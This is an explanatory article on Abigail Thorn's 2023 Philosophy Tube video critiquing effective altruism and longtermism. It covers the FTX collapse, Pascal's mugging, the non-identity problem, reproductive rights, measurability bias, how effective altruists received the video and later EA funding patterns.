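# Abigail Thorn's Philosophy Tube critique of effective altruism and longtermism

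## Who is Abigail Thorn, and what is the effective altruism video?

Abigail Thorn is an English actor, playwright and YouTuber whose channel, Philosophy Tube, explains philosophy to a general audience. Her 42-minute video *The Rich Have Their Own Ethics: Effective Altruism & the Crypto Crash* (2023) examines effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and acts on them. The video came out three months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's most prominent donors. Thorn also challenges longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and asks whether a movement that relies on rich donors can change the arrangements that made them rich.

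Thorn started Philosophy Tube in 2013, after tuition fees in England had tripled, and said she wanted to give away a philosophy degree for free. The early videos were talks to camera about figures such as Descartes and Kant. In 2015 she graduated top of her year from the University of St Andrews with a Scottish Master of Arts in philosophy, which is an undergraduate degree. In 2018 she moved into a studio and began writing videos with costumes, sets and characters. Her play *The Prince*, in which characters from Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 1* become self-aware and try to escape his works, ran in London in September and October 2022. Nebula, the subscription streaming service that funded the play, released a filmed performance in February 2023, the same month as the video on effective altruism.

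Thorn is openly left-wing. Politics/Letters' *On BreadTube* counts her among the prominent "BreadTubers", a loose group of left-wing video essayists, many of them former academics. Effective altruists knew her politics before watching, and several expected a much harsher video.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

The movement's founding argument dates from 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning and nobody else is around. Most people agree that you should save the child, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argued that distance does not remove this duty, and children elsewhere are dying of causes that money could prevent. The Daily Herald compares the pond's standing among effective altruists to that of a biblical story. It dates the movement's name to 2011, when a group led by William MacAskill and others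 coined it and founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, also co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill* summarizes the idea as helping others "by as much as possible with our time and money".

In practice, effective altruists focus mostly on global health and poverty, animal welfare (especially for farmed animals), and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

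The movement's most famous piece of career advice is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The reasoning is that a trader who gives away half a large salary may pay for more malaria nets than an aid worker could ever hand out. Critics often leave out the limits on this advice. By 2015, 80,000 Hours was already saying that under a fifth of people should earn to give, and it tells readers not to take harmful jobs even if they expect the donations to outweigh the harm. One forum commenter replied that many people who joined after 2015 still heard mainly about earning to give, including from other effective altruists.

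Weak longtermism is the view that the long-term future is one key moral priority among others, while strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding one. Many people who work on existential risk hold neither view, since wanting one's grandchildren to survive is reason enough to worry about pandemics or nuclear war.

Thorn read the two books that did most to introduce these ideas to general readers. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that future people count morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that what we do now can make their lives better or worse. He wants readers to care about humanity's survival and also about which values the world settles into, because bad values could last a very long time. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, argues that humanity's power to destroy itself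 has grown faster than its wisdom, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. He proposes making humanity safe before holding a "long reflection", in which humanity works out what kind of future it wants. Thorn preferred Ord's book, and several of the effective altruists who watched her video agreed.

### FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried

The best first-hand account of how Sam Bankman-Fried came to effective altruism is MacAskill's, in his interview with Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024). The two met over lunch in 2012, before MacAskill's careers talk in the Boston area. Bankman-Fried was active in vegan advocacy and on a forum about utilitarian ethics, and was weighing earning to give against politics and journalism. Within about six months he had an internship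 at the trading firm Jane Street. MacAskill believes Bankman-Fried later gave away about half his pay there, mostly to animal causes, with some going to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Bankman-Fried then set up Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency, and in 2019 FTX, an exchange where other people could trade it. Before FTX existed, a group of Alameda staff, some of them effective altruists, told him that the company would fail under his leadership and that either he or they must go. They left and described him as reckless. MacAskill now thinks the episode foreshadowed what came later. He told Greenberg that by 2021, when both companies were apparently worth billions and leading venture capital firms had invested in FTX, the former staff he knew mostly thought that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had grown up. One of them kept most of his life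 savings on the exchange. This complicates Thorn's charge in the video that the movement's leaders did not listen to warnings, because some of the people best placed to give a warning had stopped believing it.

FTX and longtermism were directly connected, through money as well as ideas. By the end of 2021, Bankman-Fried was planning to give away around $100 million in 2022 and billions later. Through 2022, MacAskill was an unpaid, part-time adviser to the Future Fund, the branch of Bankman-Fried's foundation that focused on existential risk.

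FTX collapsed within days. Unlike a bank, an exchange is not supposed to lend out its customers' deposits, and Bankman-Fried had publicly assured customers that FTX did not. In November 2022, after someone leaked an Alameda balance sheet, customers lost confidence and rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. MacAskill says over a million people could not get their money out.

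Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues pleaded guilty. He pleaded not guilty, and a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in late 2023, months after Thorn's video appeared. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. On 12 June 2026, a federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction and wrote that he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). He applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to review both the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud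 Conviction*).

### The video and its sources

Thorn released the video first on Nebula, then on YouTube on 24 February 2023 (a citation that gives the year as 2022 is wrong). It opens with Thorn, in tall platform shoes, telling a conference of bankers to resign. Her guest is F1nn5ter, a British streamer. One viewer described it as a normal Philosophy Tube video in which F1nn5ter just happens to be around. Four chapters follow the introduction.

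| Starts at | Chapter | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Intro | 2½ minutes |
| 2:23 | What is Effective Altruism? | 5 minutes |
| 7:27 | Who is Sam Bankman-Fried? | 8 minutes |
| 15:23 | What is Longtermism? | 15 minutes |
| 30:34 | How Do We Change the World? | 11½ minutes |

The first chapter explains the movement, with some teasing. Thorn mentions that Elon Musk recommended MacAskill's book, compares a fundraiser for a trans healthcare charity with a charity that distributes medicine against trachoma (an eye infection that can blind), and tells her viewers that they are not so different from the typical effective altruist. In the Bankman-Fried chapter, she discusses the crash and who makes decisions inside the movement, quoting Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had criticised its institutions on its own forum. The longtermism chapter covers the two books and the arithmetic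 of tiny probabilities and huge benefits. The last chapter is about philanthropy, power and changing the system.

In a comment under the video, Thorn wrote that she had tried her "very best to keep things even-handed and educational". The video's description links to her bibliography, and most critics of effective altruism in the popular media have not provided one.

Her reading list had come up on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, before the video was out. One commenter thought the list was fair on a simple count of friendly and hostile sources, but worried that it covered most of the events, people and ideas only through secondary sources, most of which were negative and many misleading in some significant way. A careful reader would normally check such pieces against published replies, the commenter argued, but these replies were almost entirely on blogs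 and the forum, while Thorn seemed to be reading academic work, magazines and newspapers. The commenter expected her to try to be balanced and thoughtful, but predicted that the video would have many of the same flaws as its sources.

The prediction came partly true. Forum readers thought the weakest part of the video was a quotation from the anti-poverty campaigner Anthony Kalulu, and they had already criticised the article it came from in detail. *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"*, written by an effective altruist, checked Thorn's claim that some of the short-term projects the movement favours have had bad long-term effects. It found that her source describes how such harm could happen but gives no case where it did. But Thorn read MacAskill and Ord herself, and she twice criticised Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of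 the movement's fiercest critics, for going too far or being unfair. She would have had little reason to do that if she had simply absorbed the hostile literature. The commenter was right about particular claims but, judging by the reactions, I think too gloomy about the video as a whole.

### How effective altruists received it

MacAskill, Ord and the movement's other leaders do not appear to have answered the video in public. MacAskill sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that had commissioned a law firm to investigate its dealings with FTX. He told Clearer Thinking that the charity firmly wanted board members not to speak publicly until the investigation was over, which would explain his silence about Bankman-Fried better than his silence about longtermism.

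The rest is mostly a handful of posts and comments on the forum, including one thread about the video that drew eleven comments. These people chose to watch a long video about their own movement and write about it, and some were already fans of the channel, so their reactions are a poor guide to what effective altruists in general thought.

That small group responded warmly. Jessica Wen, who co-directed High Impact Engineers, a group that advises engineers on doing good with their careers, had followed Thorn for about as long as she had followed effective altruism. She called the criticisms fair and recommended the video, but found its picture of the movement slightly simplistic. Another commenter thought it "actually very even handed" for a leftist critic and one of the better criticisms they had seen recently. This commenter credited Thorn with not blaming the FTX collapse directly on EA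 philosophy, and paraphrased her as suggesting that the movement's desire for influence may have made it an easy target. *Some Reflections* judged the criticism to be in good faith and singled out Thorn's account of earning to give as surprisingly accurate.

The most common complaint, from admirers and detractors alike, was that Thorn says almost nothing about animals. The complaint is fair, because animal welfare is one of the movement's three main causes and fits badly with a picture of effective altruism as a moral code for the rich. It was also Bankman-Fried's first cause, so it belonged even in the story she was telling.

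Others disliked the title. One objected that most effective altruists are not rich, and in the movement's own 2019 survey over 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left. That is good evidence that the members aren't conservatives, but weaker evidence against a criticism of where the money comes from. A movement of left-leaning graduates can still depend on a few billionaires, and in 2022 effective altruism was counting on a good deal of money from Bankman-Fried. The same commenter complained that nearly a third of the running time went on longtermism and FTX. Judging by the chapter timings, it was about 55%, which makes the complaint stronger. Another viewer thought the video started well but fizzled out after 35 minutes, avoiding the key disagreements and discussing AI safety only thinly. This viewer wished Thorn had included a conversation with an effective altruist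 in the video.

Near the end of the video, according to a forum commenter who quotes her, Thorn tells her audience, "I would never tell you to either join or not join" the movement. She says her job is to tell viewers what the theory says and why people believe it. The commenter was not convinced, arguing that Thorn had spent much of the video presenting effective altruists as conservative capitalists and techno-utopians, and had left out ideas they consider basic, such as choosing a cause by how important, tractable and neglected it is. Another forum user was instead disappointed that Thorn didn't take a side. She asks whether to work within existing structures or overthrow them and leaves viewers to decide, but this user wanted her to say that oppressive structures should go, and that people should meanwhile use whatever exists to reduce suffering.

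Thorn doesn't say whether viewers should join, and even sympathetic viewers noticed that she never takes an anti-EA position at the end. But the title, and her choice to spend more than half the video on a fraud and the movement's most disputed doctrine, steer viewers a fair amount before the question of joining comes up.

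## What does Thorn say is wrong with longtermism?

Thorn directs most of her objections at *What We Owe the Future* and the three steps of MacAskill's argument there: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we can make a difference to their lives.

For the first step, he asks readers to imagine dropping some glass on a hiking trail. If you knew that someone would cut themselves on it in 100 years, you would still have a reason to pick it up, even though that person may not exist yet. For the second, he told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 300,000 years. If we last only as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today, and on longer timescales there could be millions or even trillions. For the third, he says we can reduce the risk of extinction or collapse and improve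 the values that guide whatever society comes next.

These steps don't quite establish longtermism. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, points out that philosophers also matter, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives go better, yet presumably nobody would call helping philosophers a key moral priority. So MacAskill needs some way to compare the future with other causes. Effective altruists usually compare causes by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of living 100 more years adds 10 years to your life expectancy. Thorn objects to what this method recommends when the values are very large and the probabilities very small.

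### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous payoff in return. You don't believe the promise, but you can't be certain it's false. The stranger can therefore keep raising the payoff until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than your wallet.

In Thorn's version, the payoff is that someone called "Super Hitler" is never born. An effective altruist who reviewed the video on the movement's forum says that his birth would mean "the future is doomed". The chance is one in a trillion, and more than a trillion future lives are at stake. Taking exactly a trillion, the sum is:

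10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1 expected life

That is already a good price for a wallet. If the mugger now claims that a thousand times as many lives are at stake, and you leave the probability alone, the sum becomes:

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 expected lives

The mugger now beats any charity that could save a few hundred lives with the same money, and can add more zeros for free.

One way to avoid this problem, described in the forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, is to assume that the chance that someone can affect a given number of people falls in proportion to that number. A claim about 10¹⁵ lives then gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so the expected value stays at one life and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. According to the entry, the case for working on existential risk still holds. But longtermists also claim that a few people alive now can affect a vast number of future lives, and it isn't obvious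 why the probability of that claim shouldn't be reduced in the same way.

The reviewer replied more simply that Ord's one in six is far higher than one in a trillion. MacAskill makes the same argument to 80,000 Hours with a smaller probability. He puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction this century at about 0.5%, roughly his lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, a risk he wears a seatbelt to reduce. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future*, thinks MacAskill would claim something like a 1% chance of affecting the far future, which is too high to count as a mugging.

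Any one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is much lower. MacAskill responds by considering the group's chance of success. If a protest movement has a 10% chance of changing a policy and you are one of its thousand members, your share of that chance is one in 10,000, and joining may be a good use of your time.

Another forum commenter thought the appeal to Ord's estimate missed the point, because the small probability that matters is that of an enormous future, with people spreading across the galaxy and filling it with digital minds. A high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of surviving 80 centuries would be (5/6)⁸⁰, or about one in two million. Longtermists who expect a vast future therefore have to believe that the danger is temporary, and MacAskill does talk about humanity reaching "a kind of safe place".

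The reviewer answered that Thorn's trillion lives do not require anything so exotic, and estimated that humanity would reach that number in 800 years. This estimate is too low by a factor of ten. If 10 billion people live 80 years each, a trillion lives is 100 successive populations, which takes about 8,000 years. The reviewer's broader point still holds, because 8,000 years is short compared with the 300,000 years that humans have already existed.

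The mugging objection is stronger against strong longtermism than against ordinary concern about extinction, which doesn't depend on the future being large. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 0.5% chance of killing everyone amounts to 40 million expected deaths, without counting future people. A project that cut that risk by a tenth would save 4 million lives in expectation. Strong longtermism does depend on the future being vast, because otherwise the future could not outweigh everything we might do for people now.

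MacAskill defends only the weak form in the book, and told 80,000 Hours that he is less happy to defend the strong one in public. But Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, notes that MacAskill had already defended it in a 2021 paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. This makes some people suspicious when longtermists say that you needn't accept the stranger ideas to care about existential risk. A vegan forum commenter compared it to vegans campaigning against one especially cruel kind of farming, where the argument may be good but listeners wonder what the campaigners really want.

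MacAskill doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle. He told 80,000 Hours that every decision theory that ignores tiny chances of enormous value has some other very counterintuitive result, and that philosophers have "no good answer". In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, but after ten bets the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Cowen said that Bankman-Fried had accepted the bet. MacAskill's intuition was to refuse this sort of gamble, but he admitted that refusing would be hard to defend.

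Thorn's mugging argument is therefore a serious objection to strong longtermism, and MacAskill more or less concedes the theoretical point. But it applies only weakly to most of the work longtermists fund.

### People who do not exist yet

Thorn also disputes the first step of the argument. According to a forum commenter's paraphrase, she thinks morality concerns how people treat one another, and that anyone who doesn't exist yet falls outside it. The commenter found this hand-wavy.

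Taken literally, the claim would excuse carelessness that hurts anyone born later. Alexander's *Book Review* quotes a variation on the broken glass example, in which you return to the trail ten years later and see a child cut herself. You are relieved to learn that she is eight, because she didn't exist when you dropped the bottle.

But Thorn has a better, related argument, which she illustrates with a bus. Catching a bus slightly changes other people's days. If it delays a couple by a few minutes, they may conceive at a different moment, from a different sperm, and have a different child. That child's life will then change when other people meet and have children, so after a few generations the population consists of different people. One viewer objected in a comment on the video that staying off the bus has equally large effects, so the two responsibilities cancel out. That may be a good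 reason not to feel guilty about catching a bus, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about identity.

The puzzle is what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem. Suppose a government chooses between a strict climate policy and a lax one. The choice changes where people work, how they travel and whom they meet, and therefore which people are born. A woman born in 2150 under the lax policy lives in a hotter, poorer world, but under the strict policy she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the lax policy harmed her. The speaker in Carnegie Council's *Climate Change and Non Identity* considers this a more radical challenge to common-sense morality than the fact that millions of people cause climate change together.

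Combined with Thorn's claim, the problem means that a government would count climate damage only to people who are already alive. It would still have a reason to act, because today's children may live to see 2100, but it would give no weight to damage after their deaths. Few people who care about the climate, on the left or anywhere else, would accept that.

Plant uses the same problem against MacAskill's third step. If our choices change who exists, we can't make future people's lives go better, because we can only replace one set of people with another. I don't think this succeeds as an objection to caring about the future. As Wolfendale explains, we can owe something to whoever comes to exist. A baby food company has a duty to the babies who eat its food, and doesn't need to know which babies those will be. Likewise, we can have a duty not to ruin the climate for the people who come after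 us, whoever they are.

Parfit later gave a talk in which he hoped to undo some of the damage his writing on the problem had done. He asked his audience whether it would be bad if everyone chose to live for a thousand years in a way that left them unable to have children. Nobody would die early, but human history would end.

Thorn's claim is most plausible here, in a narrower form. Many philosophers think that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people, an idea MacAskill calls the intuition of neutrality. Accepting it greatly changes how bad extinction seems. Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 9 billion people out of 10 billion with one that kills all 10 billion. If only the dead count, the second war is worse by a billion deaths. If we also count everyone who would have lived, the extra loss is 50 quadrillion people, according to *Book Review*, which uses MacAskill's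 figure for a stable population that lasts another 500 million years.

MacAskill argues against neutrality with the case of a woman who has a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have migraines; if she takes supplements first, she will have a different child without them. Neutrality seems to imply that each option is exactly as good as having no child, and therefore that the two are equally good, which is plainly wrong. Wolfendale relays the philosopher Kieran Setiya's reply that even if becoming a poet is neither better nor worse than becoming a philosopher, it doesn't follow that being an unemployed philosopher is as good as being an employed one. Setiya's reply seems right to me, so MacAskill's case doesn't refute neutrality. Greaves, however, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* that philosophers have been too quick to assume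 that existing can't be better for someone than never existing.

Even if Thorn is right about neutrality, part of longtermism still holds. Many people will probably live in the future whatever we do, and MacAskill says we can try to leave them a flourishing society instead of a permanent dictatorship.

We may not be able to do this reliably, and the bus example makes it look harder. If catching a bus changes who is born, so does any attempt to improve the next million years, and nobody can check the results. MacAskill called this "a great objection". He replied that it applies just as much to malaria nets, whose effects centuries from now are equally unknown, and that people who try carefully to do good should do at least slightly better than chance. This reply works against critics who are confident about the long-run effects of nets, but not against someone who only wants to save lives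 today.

### Reproductive rights

Thorn's sharpest complaint about *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted by the forum reviewer, is that it has "almost zero discussion of reproductive rights". She said you could tell a man had written it. If she had written a book about our duties to unborn people, she would have put "Do not use this book to criminalize abortion!" on page 1, in 72-point type.

The reviewer checked the book and found that MacAskill calls having children a deeply personal choice, doesn't think we should scold people who decide against it, and says governments should not limit access to contraception or ban abortion. Schliesser (2023) gives the page as 188 in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*. Thorn's "almost zero" may be accurate about length, but it left the reviewer with the false impression that MacAskill was blasé about abortion.

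A commenter defended her, arguing that the passage appears abruptly and reads like a throwaway because MacAskill neither supports it with his earlier reasoning nor returns to it. The surrounding argument does tend toward the opposite view. MacAskill holds that adding people with good lives makes the world better, other things being equal, and he encourages readers to consider having children.

MacAskill had given some reasons a month before publication, when Cowen asked whether effective altruists should be anti-abortion. He said that the number of people alive today matters far less than whether humanity survives, and that restricting women's rights is very unlikely to be the best way to get larger families. Cowen answered that it might be the 37th-best way and still have positive expected value. MacAskill then turned to other moral views, saying that it is good to give to charity but we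 shouldn't lock up people who don't. That is a decent argument for abortion rights, but it comes from outside longtermism, which supports the commenter's complaint that the book's own reasoning doesn't justify them.

Schliesser worries instead that ruling out bans still leaves governments free to encourage births among people whose children they expect to become taxpayers and inventors. He notes that population ethics has often become entangled with eugenics.

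The reviewer had seen no evidence, outside Philosophy Tube, of anyone reading the book as a case against abortion, but there was some on the same forum. In December 2022, two months before the video, an effective altruist was defending a long post there that quoted MacAskill repeatedly and argued for reducing abortions by voluntary means. It proposed suspending support for charities that lower the number of births until someone had reviewed the ethics. The post excluded coercion, so it isn't the misuse that Thorn feared, but it shows that a sympathetic reader could get from MacAskill's premises to opposing abortion. Thorn was right that the book needed to say more, though she was unfair about what it does say.

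### Why she preferred *The Precipice*

According to Jessica Wen's summary of the video, Thorn found Ord's book more detailed and persuasive than MacAskill's, and thought it considered more points of view. Wen agreed, though she found Ord's book drier. Thorn also thought MacAskill's treatment of AI risk was thin.

The books' arguments also rest on different assumptions. MacAskill devotes a chapter to population ethics and ends up close to the total view, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. That view implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Someone who doubts that merely possible people count will have trouble accepting that chapter's argument, but can still take Ord's warnings about extinction seriously.

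Ord also gives his long reflection more space than MacAskill does. MacAskill doubts that anything like it will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate. Even so, Thorn thought both men said far too little about who gets to define progress.

### The debate since the video

MacAskill has changed his mind about which objection is strongest. In 2022 he told 80,000 Hours that he worried most about ideas we haven't had yet, because people in the 19th century missed considerations that now seem crucial and we are probably missing some too. According to a listener's summary, he told the podcaster Sam Harris after Bankman-Fried's sentencing that the best criticism since his book came out was that AI might be more of a near-term threat than a long-term one, not the Pascal's mugging type of argument.

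Plant had made a related point in 2023. Pandemics, wars and advanced AI already threaten people alive today, so it is unclear how much longtermism changes what we should do. This objection is uncomfortable for longtermists because it implies that their projects can be justified without their philosophy.

The academic argument has continued in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a free 30-chapter collection from Oxford University Press. It includes both critics and defenders, and its editors disagree with each other. Greaves co-wrote the case for strong longtermism, while David Thorstad is one of its best-known critics. Thorstad questions how longtermists estimate the number of future people, and whether they should start from how many people the universe could support or from ordinary population forecasts.

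One forum commenter thinks that Greaves and MacAskill had already answered him. By their figures, donating to asteroid tracking does more than twice as much long-term good as donating to a top global health charity does in the short term, even on fairly low estimates of the future's value. Another commenter says that most of the few people developing the case for longtermism have since moved on to other projects, mainly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected and they decided that philosophical work on AI was more urgent. This commenter thinks the damage FTX did to the word's reputation was only a small part of the reason.

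## What does Thorn say about measurement, rich donors and power?

Thorn criticises longtermism for pursuing tiny chances of enormous benefits. She also accuses effective altruists of almost the opposite, measurability bias, the tendency to favour actions whose effects are easy to measure over actions that may do more good but are hard to measure.

According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorn's argument starts with systemic change, which alters the laws, institutions or economic arrangements that produce a problem rather than relieving its effects. People usually can't measure the results of such change in advance, so a movement that relies on measurement will lean against it. Measurement also leaves a lot undecided, and Thorn says "business clout" fills the gap. She thinks this explains why Westerners lead so many of the movement's top-rated charities. Philanthropy then protects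 the rich from criticism of how they got their money, as it did in the nineteenth century.

Thorn credits Peter Singer with discussing measurability bias, but says MacAskill never tackles it. In a passage that *Some Reflections* quotes, she says none of the EA philosophers she has read "quite seem to understand the depth of this issue".

Work on animals, which the video barely mentions, provides a good example of the bias. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary looked at the 2019 recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators, a group linked to the movement. Of the eight recommended organisations that worked on farmed animals, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and two sought structural change. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of the short-term effects of welfare work than of the long-term effects of changing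 the system. That is the preference Thorn describes, although it doesn't show which kind of work would have helped more animals.

### MrBeast and the cost of waiting

In early 2023 the YouTuber MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson) paid for operations that restored the sight of 1,000 people. Thorn imagines an effective altruist asking whether that isn't worth celebrating, since these people were blind yesterday and can see today. She objects that neither MrBeast nor the effective altruist goes on to ask how we change the world. A New Statesman article that made much the same objection reported that Donaldson defended himself on Twitter by promising to give away all his money before he dies.

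Suppose, using invented numbers, that you can spend the same money either on operations certain to cure 1,000 people or on a campaign for a reform that would help each of 100,000 people as much. You think the campaign has a 0.1% to 5% chance of success.

Operations: 100% × 1,000 = 1,000 people

Reform, low estimate: 0.1% × 100,000 = 100 people

Reform, high estimate: 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 people

The reform is the better choice if its chance of success is above 1%, but your range runs from well below that to well above it. Averaging the two ends doesn't help much. The ordinary average is about 2.5%, which favours the reform, but the geometric average, which many people prefer for numbers that differ by a factor of 50, is about 0.7% and favours the operations. Somebody has to pick a number, and Thorn worries that it will be the person with the most influence.

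Chappell (2023) replies in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that effective altruists should work for systemic change if their evidence suggests it is the better bet, and that otherwise they have no good reason to prefer it. He adds that people who want to do the most good should correct any bias that stops them. They don't need a randomised trial, because the record of the civil rights movement, for example, is also evidence of what activism can achieve.

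This is a good defence of the movement's principles. But Thorn asks whose reading of uncertain evidence the movement will trust, and Chappell sets aside the question of whether relying on a few billionaires distorts its organisations and culture.

His other reply is harder for her to answer. Effective altruists spend a lot on preventing existential risks, and nobody can measure that work well either. Thorn could say that her two complaints apply to different parts of the movement. Even so, if the movement neglects campaigns against inequality, the difficulty of measuring their effects can't be the only reason, because it is willing to fund speculative research on AI. Clout might explain the neglect, or effective altruists might think those campaigns less promising.

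One forum commenter objected, more practically, that Thorn never discusses opportunity cost. If donors pay for reform instead of treatment, some people will die of preventable diseases while the reformers work. GiveWell researches where donations do the most good, and Chappell says the top charities it recommends save a child's life for about $5,000 on average. A $5 million campaign would therefore have to do more good than saving 1,000 children.

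The commenter accepted that reform might be worth this sacrifice, but thought that anyone recommending it should say why. I agree, and the lack of such an explanation is the biggest gap in this part of Thorn's case. But anyone recommending the operations should also justify what they give up. In the illustration, if the reform really has a 5% chance of success, paying for the operations means helping 4,000 fewer people in expectation.

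### What effective altruists fund

Thorn says the movement tends to favour small, short-term projects that don't address the causes of problems. *Some Reflections* replied that this may describe the movement's early years, but that by 2019 only 28–32% of the most engaged effective altruists were clearly working on short-term, easily measured projects. The reviewer conceded that about 70% of the money still went to near-term work.

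The 2019 columns below come from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which calls its figures extremely rough. The last column comes from the movement's 2024 survey.

| Cause | Money, 2019 | People, 2019 | People, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 12% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 27% |
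| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| Near-term US policy | 8% | – | – |
| Movement building, rationality and choosing causes | 6% | 37% | 25% |
| Other | 9% | 26% | 15% |

The surveys covered slightly different groups, so small changes between the last two columns mean little. But Thorn's description clearly fits the movement's money better than its people. Even so, the 70% of the money counted as near-term includes US policy and scientific research, so not all of it goes to work that is easy to measure.

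Some of the global health money also pays for policy change. *Some Reflections* mentions the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which works with governments to get lead out of paint, and the RESET Alcohol Initiative, which supports measures such as alcohol taxes. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has done more of this. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes it as the earliest major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns to build more housing and has helped change the law in California and New York. The letter also says the funder's grants have improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, largely by getting companies to change their supply chains.

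These are systemic changes by any ordinary definition, so the claim that effective altruists ignore systemic change is wrong. But Thorn is criticizing a system that lets some people become very rich while others stay poor, and new housing laws and better conditions for hens leave most of that system unchanged.

The amounts have grown a lot since 2019, when 80,000 Hours put the total at $416 million. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), who count a wider set of donors, estimate about $1.2 billion for 2024. Coefficient Giving alone directed over $1 billion in 2025, and its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025, some of it Coefficient Giving's money, so the two totals overlap. GiveWell (2026) says $309 million of this went to programmes outside its list of top charities.

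A reliable split by cause for 2025 is harder to find. A forum user called Jacco compiled the published grants and at first saw a steady decline since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after adding missing donors and late reports.

The biggest change came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell expects its grants this year to approach or exceed $1 billion in total.

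Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) partly supports Thorn. The main reason it gives for the increase is that GiveWell's best unfunded projects looked like better value than the alternatives. But it also says that health programmes are easier to scale up than advocacy or research, and that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops than much of what Coefficient Giving funds. So when a funder needs to spend a lot of money quickly, measurable work has an advantage even if nobody is biased against reform.

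However, "small-scale" is no longer accurate, because one of the grants pays for adding iron to wheat flour in India, which GiveWell expects to reach about 30 million people a year at roughly 17 cents each.

### Would a poor person name an EA charity?

Thorn quotes the Ugandan campaigner Anthony Kalulu, who wrote that there is "no chance" someone in abject poverty would name an EA-supported charity that had done more for them than traditional aid agencies. She adds that the movement's leaders don't really want to talk about this.

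Taken literally, Kalulu's claim is false. GiveDirectly, a charity that many effective altruists support, sends cash to people in poverty, including in Uganda, and its projects include two-year and twelve-year basic incomes for 40 villages. People who receive this money are quite likely to say it made a difference. MrBeast's charity has since raised money with GiveDirectly, according to *Video AMA and transcript*, so he is an awkward example of someone who ignores what poor people want.

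Kalulu would probably be right about a poor person chosen at random, but only because the charities are small. Effective altruists gave about $185 million to global health in 2019, or 26 cents for each of the 700 million people in extreme poverty. Most poor people have never received anything from an EA charity, but that is not evidence of how much the charities help the people they reach.

His test also misses some of the people who benefit most. If a bed net stops a child from catching malaria, her parents never find out that it saved her life. They may be much more grateful to an agency that built a school.

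Anthony Kalulu, a farmer in eastern Uganda, makes a better argument in a forum post of his own. He writes that people there depend on agriculture, and that to them the "most good" means things like reliable markets for their produce, more than mosquito nets or deworming tablets. GiveDirectly partly answers this by letting people decide how to spend its cash grants, but a farmer can't buy a reliable market with a grant. Thorn would have done better to quote this passage, because it supports her question about who decides what counts as good.

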